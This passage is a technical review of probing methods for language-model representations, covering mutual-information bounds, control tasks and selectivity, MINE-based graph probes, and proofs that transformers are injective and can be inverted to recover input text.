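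None of the 50 networks trained on BERT's Turkish vectors was the strongest probe available. A stronger one would identify the word from BERT's vector, look up its fastText vector and pass that to the fastText probe. The definition of I(T;R) allows this probe, even though much of its accuracy comes from fastText's training. If it were among the candidates, the estimated gain would never be negative, apart from sampling error. Pimentel et al. attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of approximating id and the control function from a limited training set, and take them as a sign that the field needs a formal account of how easily information can be extracted.

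Their figures for English also give a rough range for the true gain. They estimated H(T | W) at 0.26 bits by counting how often each word had each tag in the corpus. Such counts tend to underestimate it, because a rare word may appear with only one of its tags. If H(T | W) is at least 0.26 bits, the true gain is at least 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03 bits. It is at most 0.39 bits, which it would reach only if BERT's vectors left no uncertainty about the tag and the fastText probe were perfect. The reported gain of 0.16 bits lies within this range, but the true gain could be several times smaller or more than twice as large.

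### Finite samples

Even a fixed probe's cross-entropy is only an estimate, because the test set is a sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard guarantee for the size of the error. If no test word can cost the probe more than F bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N independent words lies within

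F × √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the true cross-entropy. Suppose that a probe never gives any tag a probability below one in a thousand, so that F is about 10 bits. With 22,000 test words, roughly the size of the English test set, the 95% margin is 0.09 bits. With 1,700 words, roughly the size of the Tamil one, it is 0.33 bits.

The actual errors are probably smaller, since this guarantee covers the worst case and the probe's loss on most words is far below 10 bits. Scoring two probes on the same words also cancels some of the error in the gain. But words in the same sentence are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than N. The sign of a gain of a few hundredths of a bit is therefore uncertain in a language with a small test set. In an earlier version of Pimentel et al.'s paper, which covered six languages, the English gain was 5.0% rather than 4.4%.

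McAllester and Stratos also proved a more fundamental limit. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number that is, with 99% probability, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They showed that for N of at least 50, such a method will return no more than

2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. The result is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The limit applies to every possible method, and it holds even if the true mutual information is enormous.

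The proof relies on rare events. If a variable has a vast number of rare values, a sample of N draws will probably not contain any of them twice. The sample would look the same if the rare values came from a pool whose size was only a modest multiple of N², and a variable with so few values has at most about 2 ln N nats of entropy, plus a constant. A method that is valid for every distribution therefore cannot certify anything higher. Certifying 100 bits of mutual information this way would take about 90 trillion samples.

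This limit hardly matters for parts of speech. With 16 tags, H(T) is at most 4 bits, so I(T;R) cannot exceed 4 bits, while the limit is about 18 bits with just 50 samples. Because there are so few tags, a researcher can estimate H(T) accurately by counting and then subtract the cross-entropy measured on test data. The result is a lower bound on I(T;R), up to sampling error.

There is no comparable guarantee that information is absent. Establishing absence would require knowing that H(T | R) is high, and a high cross-entropy may only mean that the probe is poor. McAllester and Stratos argue more generally that a better model than anyone has yet built might always reduce the cross-entropy further.

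They nevertheless recommend estimating large amounts of mutual information as a difference between two cross-entropies, and accept that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimated gain is also a difference between two cross-entropies, so it isn't a bound either. In their tests, the method gave 54.72 bits for pairs of English and German sentences that were translations of each other, and −2.64 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero.

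### Bird's Eye: estimating information about whole graphs

The limit may matter more when T is a whole syntactic structure. In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) set out to estimate how much information BERT's vectors carry about the complete graph of a sentence, rather than the label of a single word. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which link the concepts in a sentence by their meaning and leave out details such as articles and tense. They ignored the directions and labels of the links in both.

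The method first turns each graph into numbers. An algorithm called DeepWalk takes random walks along the links and gives each node a vector from which its neighbours can be predicted. Call these graph vectors Z. Hou and Sachan then estimate I(R;Z) with a method based on MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which uses a different lower bound from the cross-entropy one:

I(R;Z) ≥ E[f(r, z)] − ln E′[exp f(r, z)]

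Here f is a small neural network that scores each pair of a word vector and a graph vector. E is the average over pairs that belong together, and E′ is the average over pairs matched at random. Training raises the bound by giving high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to random ones.

Because the two kinds of graph have different entropies, the raw estimates are not comparable. Hou and Sachan therefore place each one on a scale between two reference values. Write Î for an estimate and U for random vectors that have nothing to do with the graph. The score is

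[Î(R;Z) − Î(U;Z)] / [Î(Z;Z) − Î(U;Z)]

which is 0 if BERT's vectors are no more informative than random ones and 1 if they are as informative as the graph vectors themselves. A companion method, Worm's Eye, adds noise to the graph vectors of selected words, such as those joined by one type of dependency, and measures how much the estimate falls. Using the Penn Treebank and a corpus of AMR graphs, Hou and Sachan found that BERT encodes both kinds of structure to some degree, and syntax more than meaning.

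They present the approach as more reliable than training a probe and measuring its accuracy. But f is also a trained network, and the estimate is too low whenever f is imperfect, just as a probe's is. Subtracting Î(U;Z) is supposed to reduce this error, but a network that gives every pair the same score already gets the exact value for unrelated vectors, which is zero. The estimates for random vectors were very close to zero. This suggests that overfitting was not a serious problem, but it shows little about how far the estimate for BERT is below the true value.

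The upper reference value, Î(Z;Z), is also a problem because the mutual information between a continuous vector and itself is infinite. Hou and Sachan therefore add a little noise to one copy. The amount of noise affects Î(Z;Z), and so affects the percentage of the structure that BERT appears to encode. Comparing models on the same graphs is safer than comparing syntax with meaning, where the denominators differ.

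MINE is also unreliable when mutual information is large. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of its original accuracy guarantee. The average of exp f can depend almost entirely on rare pairs with very high scores, and a finite sample may contain none of them. In a test on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, MINE gave about 35, while the difference of cross-entropies gave 104. A 20-word sentence has 20¹⁸ possible trees, ignoring the directions and labels of the links, which allows up to 78 bits of entropy. Grammar rules out most of these trees, so the real entropy is much lower. Still, without further assumptions, one could certify at most 38 bits from about 40,000 sentences, the size of the usual Penn Treebank training set.

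### A use of the bound in vision-language models

Researchers have since applied the cross-entropy bound beyond text. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that generate a few extra vectors, called latents, before answering questions about images. Developers train these latents to resemble the part of the image that matters, on the assumption that the model will use them to find the answer. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer at two points, the latent that the model feeds back into itself and the later state from which it produces the answer. They justified the probes with the cross-entropy bound under its older name, the Barber–Agakov bound.

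In the standard version of the model, the probe was 69.1% accurate at the later state and 32.5% accurate at the latent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the answer can be decoded after the latent but not from it. They report only accuracies, and the bound needs cross-entropies, so we can't tell from the experiment how many bits either vector carries. Even with cross-entropies, the bound would support only the claim about the later state. A good score there shows that information is present, but a poor score from a linear probe at the latent gives only a weak lower bound, and a network with hidden layers might extract more. Their stronger evidence comes from a separate test, in which corrupting the latents changed the model's own accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

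## Whether a probe can learn the task by itself

Pimentel and colleagues argued for the strongest probe partly in reply to Hewitt and Liang, who had argued for restricted probes a year earlier. If a representation preserves everything in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score might then reflect the probe's training more than what the network has learned about language. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking this by giving the probe a second task that the network's own training could not have covered.

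### How a control task works

A control task keeps the vectors and randomises the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of the 45 tags, in proportion to how common each tag is. If they assigned "adverb" to *love*, every occurrence of *love* counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. To get the label right, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and have memorised that word's label in training. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data.

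They built a similar control for dependency edges, where the real task is to find the word that each word depends on. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed position would not work as a random label. Instead, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang argued that a good probe should be selective. The better a probe can produce arbitrary outputs for individual words, the less its accuracy on the real task has to reflect the linguistic properties of the representation.

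### How much the probes could memorise

The main experiments used vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer. The simplest probe was linear for tagging and bilinear for dependency edges (a bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a weighted sum of products, each multiplying an entry of one word's vector by an entry of the other's). The other probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Tagging (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Dependency edges (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
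|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small improvement may come from the probe's greater power rather than from ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, getting 71.2% of the random labels right. On dependency edges the choice of probe is harder, because the multilayer probes are three to five points more accurate but have almost no selectivity. The paper's discussion gives the bilinear probe's selectivity on this task as 16.7, but that figure comes from a version trained with dropout.

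Tagging did not need a large hidden layer. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the probe with one hidden layer still scored 97.2%, while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in tagging, as did the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, mostly did not help, and it lowered the selectivity of the tagging probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

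Control accuracy measures what a probe can memorise, not what it memorised while learning the real task. The one-hot vectors that Pimentel and colleagues used, which only identify the word, give a better idea of what the probe memorised during the real task. In English, the probe on these vectors was ten percentage points less accurate than the probe on BERT's vectors. Memorising words alone therefore cannot explain the gap, although a probe may still combine a memorised word with clues about its context.

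Hewitt and Liang found signs of such combining when they compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten with a hidden layer. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. The multilayer probes may have made it more often because they picked up separate markers of plurality and of proper nouns, and joined them in a way that ELMo had not. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because craftspeople's results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

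### A comparison of layers that depends on the probe

Several earlier studies found that ELMo's first contextual layer was better than its second for tagging. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity, and also included in it an untrained network that mixes ELMo's context-free word vectors across the sentence using random weights.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy (%) | One hidden layer: selectivity |
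|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

ELMo's first layer has the highest accuracy with both probes, but its second layer has the highest selectivity. The second layer is 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network with the linear probe, but 0.1 points less accurate with the multilayer probe. A researcher who looked only at the multilayer accuracies might conclude that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

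Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that probes use the word's identity as a feature, and that the identity is harder to read from the second layer. The linear probe's control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) fits this, falling from 75.7% on the untrained network to 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. These figures show that random labels are harder to learn from the second layer, but not that the probe relied less on word identity when tagging. The second layer's higher selectivity is also less consistent than Hewitt and Liang claim. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2) and about five points more accurate.

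### Pimentel et al.'s objections

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy". If R and T were statistically independent, no probe, however powerful, could achieve an expected cross-entropy below H(T) on new text. A probe that has learned the task has learned how T depends on R, so that dependence must exist. The same is true of the control task, where the multilayer probe stores the random labels in its weights but can apply them only because ELMo's vectors identify the words.

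They also object to the design of the control task. Real words such as *love* can be ambiguous, but the control task gives each word a single fixed label. The ideal solution is therefore a look-up table with no trained parameters. It returns the label that a word had in the training data, and the most common label for any new word. If 4% of the test words were new and a quarter of those had the most common label, the table would score 97%.

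The example shows that the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise, but not that the control task is easy for a probe. The table is given the word itself, whereas a probe must first identify the word from a vector. The table also needs an entry for every word type in the training data, so it is simple only in that it needs no training.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words. This is a fair point about language, but Hewitt and Liang were asking where the memorised facts come from. A network might give nouns similar vectors, so that a probe needs only a few examples to find them all. Or it might give every word an unrelated vector, so that the probe has to learn from its own training data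 which words are nouns. Both sets of vectors carry the same mutual information about parts of speech, so I(T;R) does not capture the difference that Hewitt and Liang wanted to detect.

Pimentel and colleagues also read the two ELMo examples differently. The multilayer probes confuse some singular and plural names but make fewer errors overall, so in their view a researcher who uses them is less likely to misjudge what the vectors contain. The linear probe scores higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, which shows at most that the information is more accessible in that layer. The multilayer probe scores nearly the same on both, as expected if both sets of vectors contain the information.

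### Two sources of a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz defended the dichotomy by decomposing the cross-entropy into H(T) − I(T;R) + fitting error. They take high mutual information to mean that the representation is rich in information about T, and a small fitting error to mean that the probe has learned the task. If H(T) is 3.61 bits, the cross-entropy is 0.40 bits both when the mutual information is 3.50 bits and the fitting error is 0.29, and when they are 3.30 and 0.09. A researcher therefore cannot tell the two cases apart from the cross-entropy alone.

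The algebra is right, and it matters when someone compares representations, but it only partly supports Hewitt and Liang's argument. Even a probe that learns the task perfectly can only lower the cross-entropy to H(T | R), so in both cases above the researcher can correctly infer at least 3.21 bits of mutual information. A well-trained probe can make one representation look better than another whose probe was fitted badly, but apart from sampling error, it can't make a representation appear to contain information it lacks.

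### Whether selectivity and gain are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz went on to argue that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' gain, which compares a representation with a version of itself that has lost some information, have nearly the same error. To compare them, they measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Let L be a word's control label, and let E_T and E_L be the probe's fitting errors on the real and control tasks. Applying the decomposition to both tasks and subtracting gives

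H_q(L | R) − H_q(T | R) = I(T;R) + E_L − E_T + [H(L) − I(L;R) − H(T)]

They treat the part in square brackets as a constant, arguing that random labels are independent of the representation. Selectivity then equals the mutual information plus a constant, with an error that depends on the difference between two fitting errors.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, however, the labels are not independent of R. The draw is random, but once it has been made, the word determines the label and the vector identifies the word. If the labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could do better than guess the most common one, and the multilayer probe got 92.8% right. Assuming that every vector identifies its word, I(L;R) is not zero but H(L), its largest possible value. The bracket becomes −H(T), which is still a constant, so the conclusion survives:

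H_q(L | R) − H_q(T | R) = I(T;R) − H(T) + E_L − E_T

The corrected formula implies that two probes on the same representation can differ in selectivity only through their fitting errors, because I(T;R) and H(T) are the same for both. The linear and multilayer probes on ELMo had nearly the same tagging accuracy, so the gap between their selectivities reflects how badly the linear probe learns random labels and is not evidence about ELMo.

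The estimated gain has a similar form, I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) + E₂ − E_T, where E₂ is the fitting error of the same kind of probe on the control vectors c(R). For a given text and control function, I(T;c(R)) is another constant. The two criteria are therefore guaranteed to rank all probes in the same order only if E_L − E₂ is the same for every probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz get this result by assuming perfect randomisation, with control labels independent of R and control vectors independent of T. A probe can then learn only how common each label is from either control. Unless the probe overfits, E_L and E₂ are both close to zero. But both criteria then favour the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the real task, which Pimentel and colleagues would have chosen without any control.

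The assumption does not hold for the fastText control, because fastText vectors carry at least 3.22 of the 3.61 bits about English parts of speech and so are far from independent of T. They also place similar words close together. A small probe may therefore tag words well from fastText but be unable to memorise random labels from BERT, which would make E₂ small and E_L large. Such a probe would have high selectivity without an especially high gain. Zhu and Rudzicz limit their conclusion to randomised controls.

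### The sweep of 10,000 settings

They also compared the criteria empirically, using part-of-speech tagging with multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of size, learning rate, weight decay and training time, and averaged each result over four runs. They then calculated Spearman correlations between the criteria, which are 1 when two criteria rank the settings identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

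| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (cross-entropy) | Selectivity: accuracy and cross-entropy | Gain: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that selectivity and gain "highly agree", because the correlations between them are about as large as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. They regard these same-criterion correlations as strong baselines. But all of the correlations are weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 means that the two criteria agree on which of two randomly chosen settings is better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more natural reading of the table is that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking almost completely. None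 of the three comparisons is between selectivity and gain with both in cross-entropy, the case the algebra describes.

The sweep gave some support to small probes, which usually did better on both criteria. A small amount of weight decay also helped. Without weight decay, however, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat the simplest ones, and on fastText vectors the smaller probes were not reliably better.

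This does not contradict the advice to use the strongest probe, since Pimentel and colleagues chose the best probe for each set of vectors separately and never proposed choosing one by its gain. The sweep applied the same settings to both sets, so a probe could achieve a high gain by doing badly on the control vectors, just as it could achieve high selectivity by doing badly on random labels.

### Control tasks in 2026

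Researchers still use control tasks, but often adapt them to rule out something other than the memorisation of words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activations. Adding one to the activations makes the model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding the vector worked, but the right answer could not be read from any intermediate layer using the model's own output layer.

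Nadaf then tried a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, in case the activations held the answer in a nonlinear form. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. To pass, a probe had to score at least 0.05 higher than a control trained on the same activations with the answers shuffled among the inputs. Five of the ten cases passed. In the clearest case, the probe on a Gemma model scored 0.91 on the task of giving a word's first letter, while its control scored 0.35.

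On the task of naming an object's colour, Nadaf rejected the probe results for all six models despite their high scores, because the controls scored at least as high. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, and the controls between 0.88 and 0.99. There are few common colours, so a probe can ignore the object, list the ten most frequent answers and nearly always include the right one.

This control exposed a shortcut based on how common the labels are, which a baseline that always lists the ten most frequent colours would also have exposed. It does not test for the memorisation that worried Hewitt and Liang, because the test objects never appeared in training and a probe could not have memorised their labels. The control is a good reason to reject the claim that the probes found colour information, but it is not evidence that the information is absent. When ten guesses cover almost every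 answer, a probe that can decode the colour can hardly score better than one that can't. Cross-entropy, or accuracy on the single best guess, would have been more sensitive. Three of the five cases that Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder are colour tasks, and each used about 17 test objects. Nadaf also acknowledges that a larger probe might find more.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for a different shortcut. They took the internal states of a model while it reasoned step by step, and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. A linear probe learned to distinguish the states that led to the correct answer from those that did not. Its average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B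 and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

States from early in the reasoning have a higher success rate, so the probe might have been detecting only position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, using position in place of word type. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. On the Llama model, the average control scores were 0.62 and 0.55, well below the 0.84 with the original labels.

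The shuffled control is good evidence that the probe uses more than position, but it doesn't show whether the probe uses information about the individual state or only about the question. Some questions may be easier to recover than others, and shuffling labels between questions destroys that pattern too. Shuffling labels within each question would help to separate the two explanations. Mehrafarin and Konstas also justify their linear probes as too simple to learn the task themselves, citing Hewitt and Liang. But Hewitt and Liang's own linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so the control scores are a better defence than the probe's linearity.

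### Limiting memorisation by counting bits

Another way to rule out memorisation is to show that the probe does not have room for the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used this argument in a study of whether language models can tell the right answer to a puzzle before they write out any reasoning. Suppose that a dataset has N true-or-false labels that are no more predictable than coin tosses, and that the model contains no information about them. If the probe's trainable parameters can hold at most P bits, its expected accuracy on the training data is limited:

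expected accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √( (ln 2 / 2) × (P / N) )

The proof starts from the fact that N random labels contain N bits. A probe that stores P bits leaves at least N − P bits unknown, an average of at least 1 − P/N per label. Fano's inequality, which relates remaining uncertainty to error rate, then gives a limit on accuracy. With 20,000 puzzles, a probe with a capacity of 1,000 bits could get at most about 63% right.

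The bound is only useful if the capacity P is small compared with the number of labels N. It reaches 100% when P is about 0.72 N, or 14,400 bits for 20,000 puzzles. Each vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the study's main model, contains 3,584 numbers, so a linear classifier with one weight per number would reach that limit at just over four bits per weight. Training the study's probe also involved learning a small adjustment to the model's input embeddings, which adds many more parameters. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that the probe's effective capacity is far smaller than the space its weights take up.

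Even a tight bound would apply only to the memorisation of random labels. The answers to puzzles follow rules, and a rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. In the earlier example of two binary numbers, the rule "noun if they differ" takes a few bits to state and labels any number of words correctly. A probe could learn such a rule without coming near its capacity. The scores in the study come from new puzzles, where memorised labels would not have helped, so the concern is that the probe itself learned to work out the answers.

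Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the probe did not learn the task by itself, from a comparison with a randomly initialised model. On the hardest set of true-or-false questions about chains of syllogisms, the probe scored 92.4% on the pretrained model and 51.7% on the random one, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of probe could not extract the answers from the random model's vectors, which were also computed from the puzzle, so pretraining must have made the answers easier to extract. Zhang and colleagues add that probes on the random model do no better than guessing, but on the easiest set with four possible answers, the probe scored 57.2% on that model, where guessing gives 25%. This was still far below the 100% it scored on the pretrained model, but the probe could do a substantial part of that task itself.

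## Whether a representation holds all the information in its sentence

Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes started from the case of a representation that preserves everything in its input. Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT's vectors do this. If so, I(T;R) is the same for every network that preserves its input, trained or untrained, and a researcher who estimates it perfectly learns nothing about the network.

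### The assumption and the proof

The argument assumes that BERT never gives the same vector to two different inputs. Write BERT(s)ᵢ for the vector of the word at position i in sentence s. For any sentences s and s′ and any positions i and j,

BERT(s)ᵢ ≠ BERT(s′)ⱼ unless s = s′ and i = j

Under this assumption, no two sentences share a sequence of vectors. There is therefore a function, BERT⁻¹, that takes the vectors back to the sentence. It may be very hard to compute, but the data-processing inequality holds for any function, and the proof applies it twice:

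1. BERT(S) is a function of S, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).
2. BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)) is a function of BERT(S), so I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))).
3. BERT⁻¹(BERT(S)) is S itself, so the last quantity equals I(T;S).

I(T;BERT(S)) can therefore be neither larger nor smaller than I(T;S), which gives

I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S))

The proof also works when R is the vector of a single word, but S must then include the word's position, because the sentence alone does not show which word T describes. If every vector is unique to its sentence and position, R identifies both, and I(T;R) = I(T;S).

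### What a perfect probe would measure

A perfect probe has a cross-entropy of H(T | R). By the theorem this equals H(T | S), the uncertainty about the tag that remains after someone has read the sentence. H(T | S) depends on the language and the annotation scheme, and BERT has no effect on it. The gain over a control that keeps only the word W becomes

I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S | W)

which is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the tag to someone who already knows the word. If the context always settles the tag, the gain is simply H(T | W), the same number for every network that meets the assumption.

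A nearly perfect probe could recover the sentence from the vectors and give it to the best available tagger. It would get the same score as the tagger, whichever layer or network the vectors came from.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe tells us about language but not about the representation. They call the search for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under their definition of probing, because the theorem already determines the answer. This conclusion is in tension with their advice to use the strongest probe, because the closer a probe comes to perfection, the less its score depends on the representation.

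They responded by calling for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Even if BERT adds no information about syntax, it may put the information in a form that a probe can learn to use from less data. They did not attempt a definition, but they warned that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

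### How much the assumption requires

Pimentel and colleagues describe the assumption that different sentences have different vectors as mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so they consider the chance of two sentences having exactly the same vector infinitesimal. They add that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would all be different.

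The counting argument shows that there are enough possible vectors for every sentence to have its own, but not that BERT assigns them that way. The argument applies equally to a network that gives every word the same vector. BERT's input layer breaks the assumption that different sentences produce different vectors, because a word in third position gets the same input vector whatever the other words are. A version of BERT without position information would break the assumption at every layer, giving *bites* the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

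The Gaussian example also shows how little uniqueness guarantees. A table that assigns a different random vector to every combination of sentence and position carries all of I(T;S). But a probe trained on some of these vectors would be no help with a new sentence, whose vectors bear no relation to the ones in the training set. On new text, its expected cross-entropy would be at least H(T), so its fitting error would be at least I(T;S). Mutual information with T is nevertheless the same for this useless table as for BERT.

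### A proof for left-to-right models

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the counting argument with a proof for decoder-only transformers. This is the architecture of GPT-2 and Llama, which process text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at their last token. The proof has four conditions:

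- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. This covers softmax, standard normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

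A toy model with two weights illustrates the proof. Suppose the tokens are numbers and the model turns a prompt (x₁, x₂) into the single number a·x₁ + b·x₂. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same number only when a + 2b = 2a + b, or a = b. On a plane whose axes are a and b, these weights form a line. A line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution land on it with probability zero.

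In a real transformer, the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. In that setting, an attention head, the component that passes information between positions, attends to the first token where the prompts differ. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that give at least one pair the same vector also has no volume. They also show that a gradient-descent step cannot map a region with volume onto a set without any, so training does not create such collisions.

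Setting the weights by hand can still produce collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector. Ordinary training also departs from the argument's conditions. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that it doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates. He also proves that if at least one setting of the weights makes a given layer free of collisions, almost every setting does. If every layer meets this condition, almost every setting makes all the layers free of collisions at once.

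### What later words reveal

These proofs do not establish Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every vector is unique to its sentence. The assumption is false for the left-to-right models that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, because a token's vector in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. For example, *love* has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour". The assumption may be true of BERT, which reads in both directions, but Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover BERT. A similar proof seems feasible because BERT's components are also real-analytic, although *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes models of this type as an open question.

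The proof for left-to-right models does give a weaker equality. Any beginning of a sentence is itself a prompt, so the vector at position i identifies the text up to and including that position. Write S≤i for this text and Rᵢ for the vector. Then

I(T;Rᵢ) = I(T;S≤i) ≤ I(T;S)

The difference between the last two quantities is the information that only the later words provide. Suppose *love* at the start of a sentence is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and the words after it always determine which. The vector of *love* then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the word's part of speech, which even the most powerful probe on that vector cannot remove.

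The missing information appears in the vectors of later words. The last vector identifies the whole sentence, so the full sequence of vectors still carries all of I(T;S). But a researcher who probes one word at a time may find that BERT's vectors carry more information about part of speech than a left-to-right model's. This would be a real difference in mutual information, caused by the left-to-right model computing each word's vector without the words that follow it.

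### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, The Pile (a large mixed collection) and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

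| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the vectors, so the growth does not show that prompts are easier to tell apart in later layers. When von Strauss divided the distances between nearest neighbours by the average vector length, the results were roughly stable across the layers of Llama and Qwen models.

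Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a second test where collisions were most likely. They took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to another prompt's, appended each vocabulary token in turn, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. If they compared only continuations of the same prompt, that figure fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 13 billion pairs.

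These tests are evidence that the theorem is relevant to trained models, but they cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they don't prove that no collisions exist. They are useful mainly because the theorem does not strictly cover how large models are trained.

### Recovering text from the vectors

Pimentel and colleagues' proof requires only that an inverse function exist. Nikolaou and colleagues showed how to compute one for left-to-right models with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer.

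Suppose the hidden text is "love is blind". The algorithm runs the model on candidate first tokens until one produces the observed first vector, which identifies *love*. It then keeps *love* fixed and tries candidates for the second token until the second vector matches, and repeats this for each later token. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most nV trials. In practice, the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

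SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. One prompt in ten was a random string of tokens, so the method does not depend on the text being predictable.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested a different gradient method on GPT-2 Small's last layer. They adjusted a continuous input vector until the model's output vector came close to the observed one, and only then tested the real tokens nearest to that input vector, one at a time. The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

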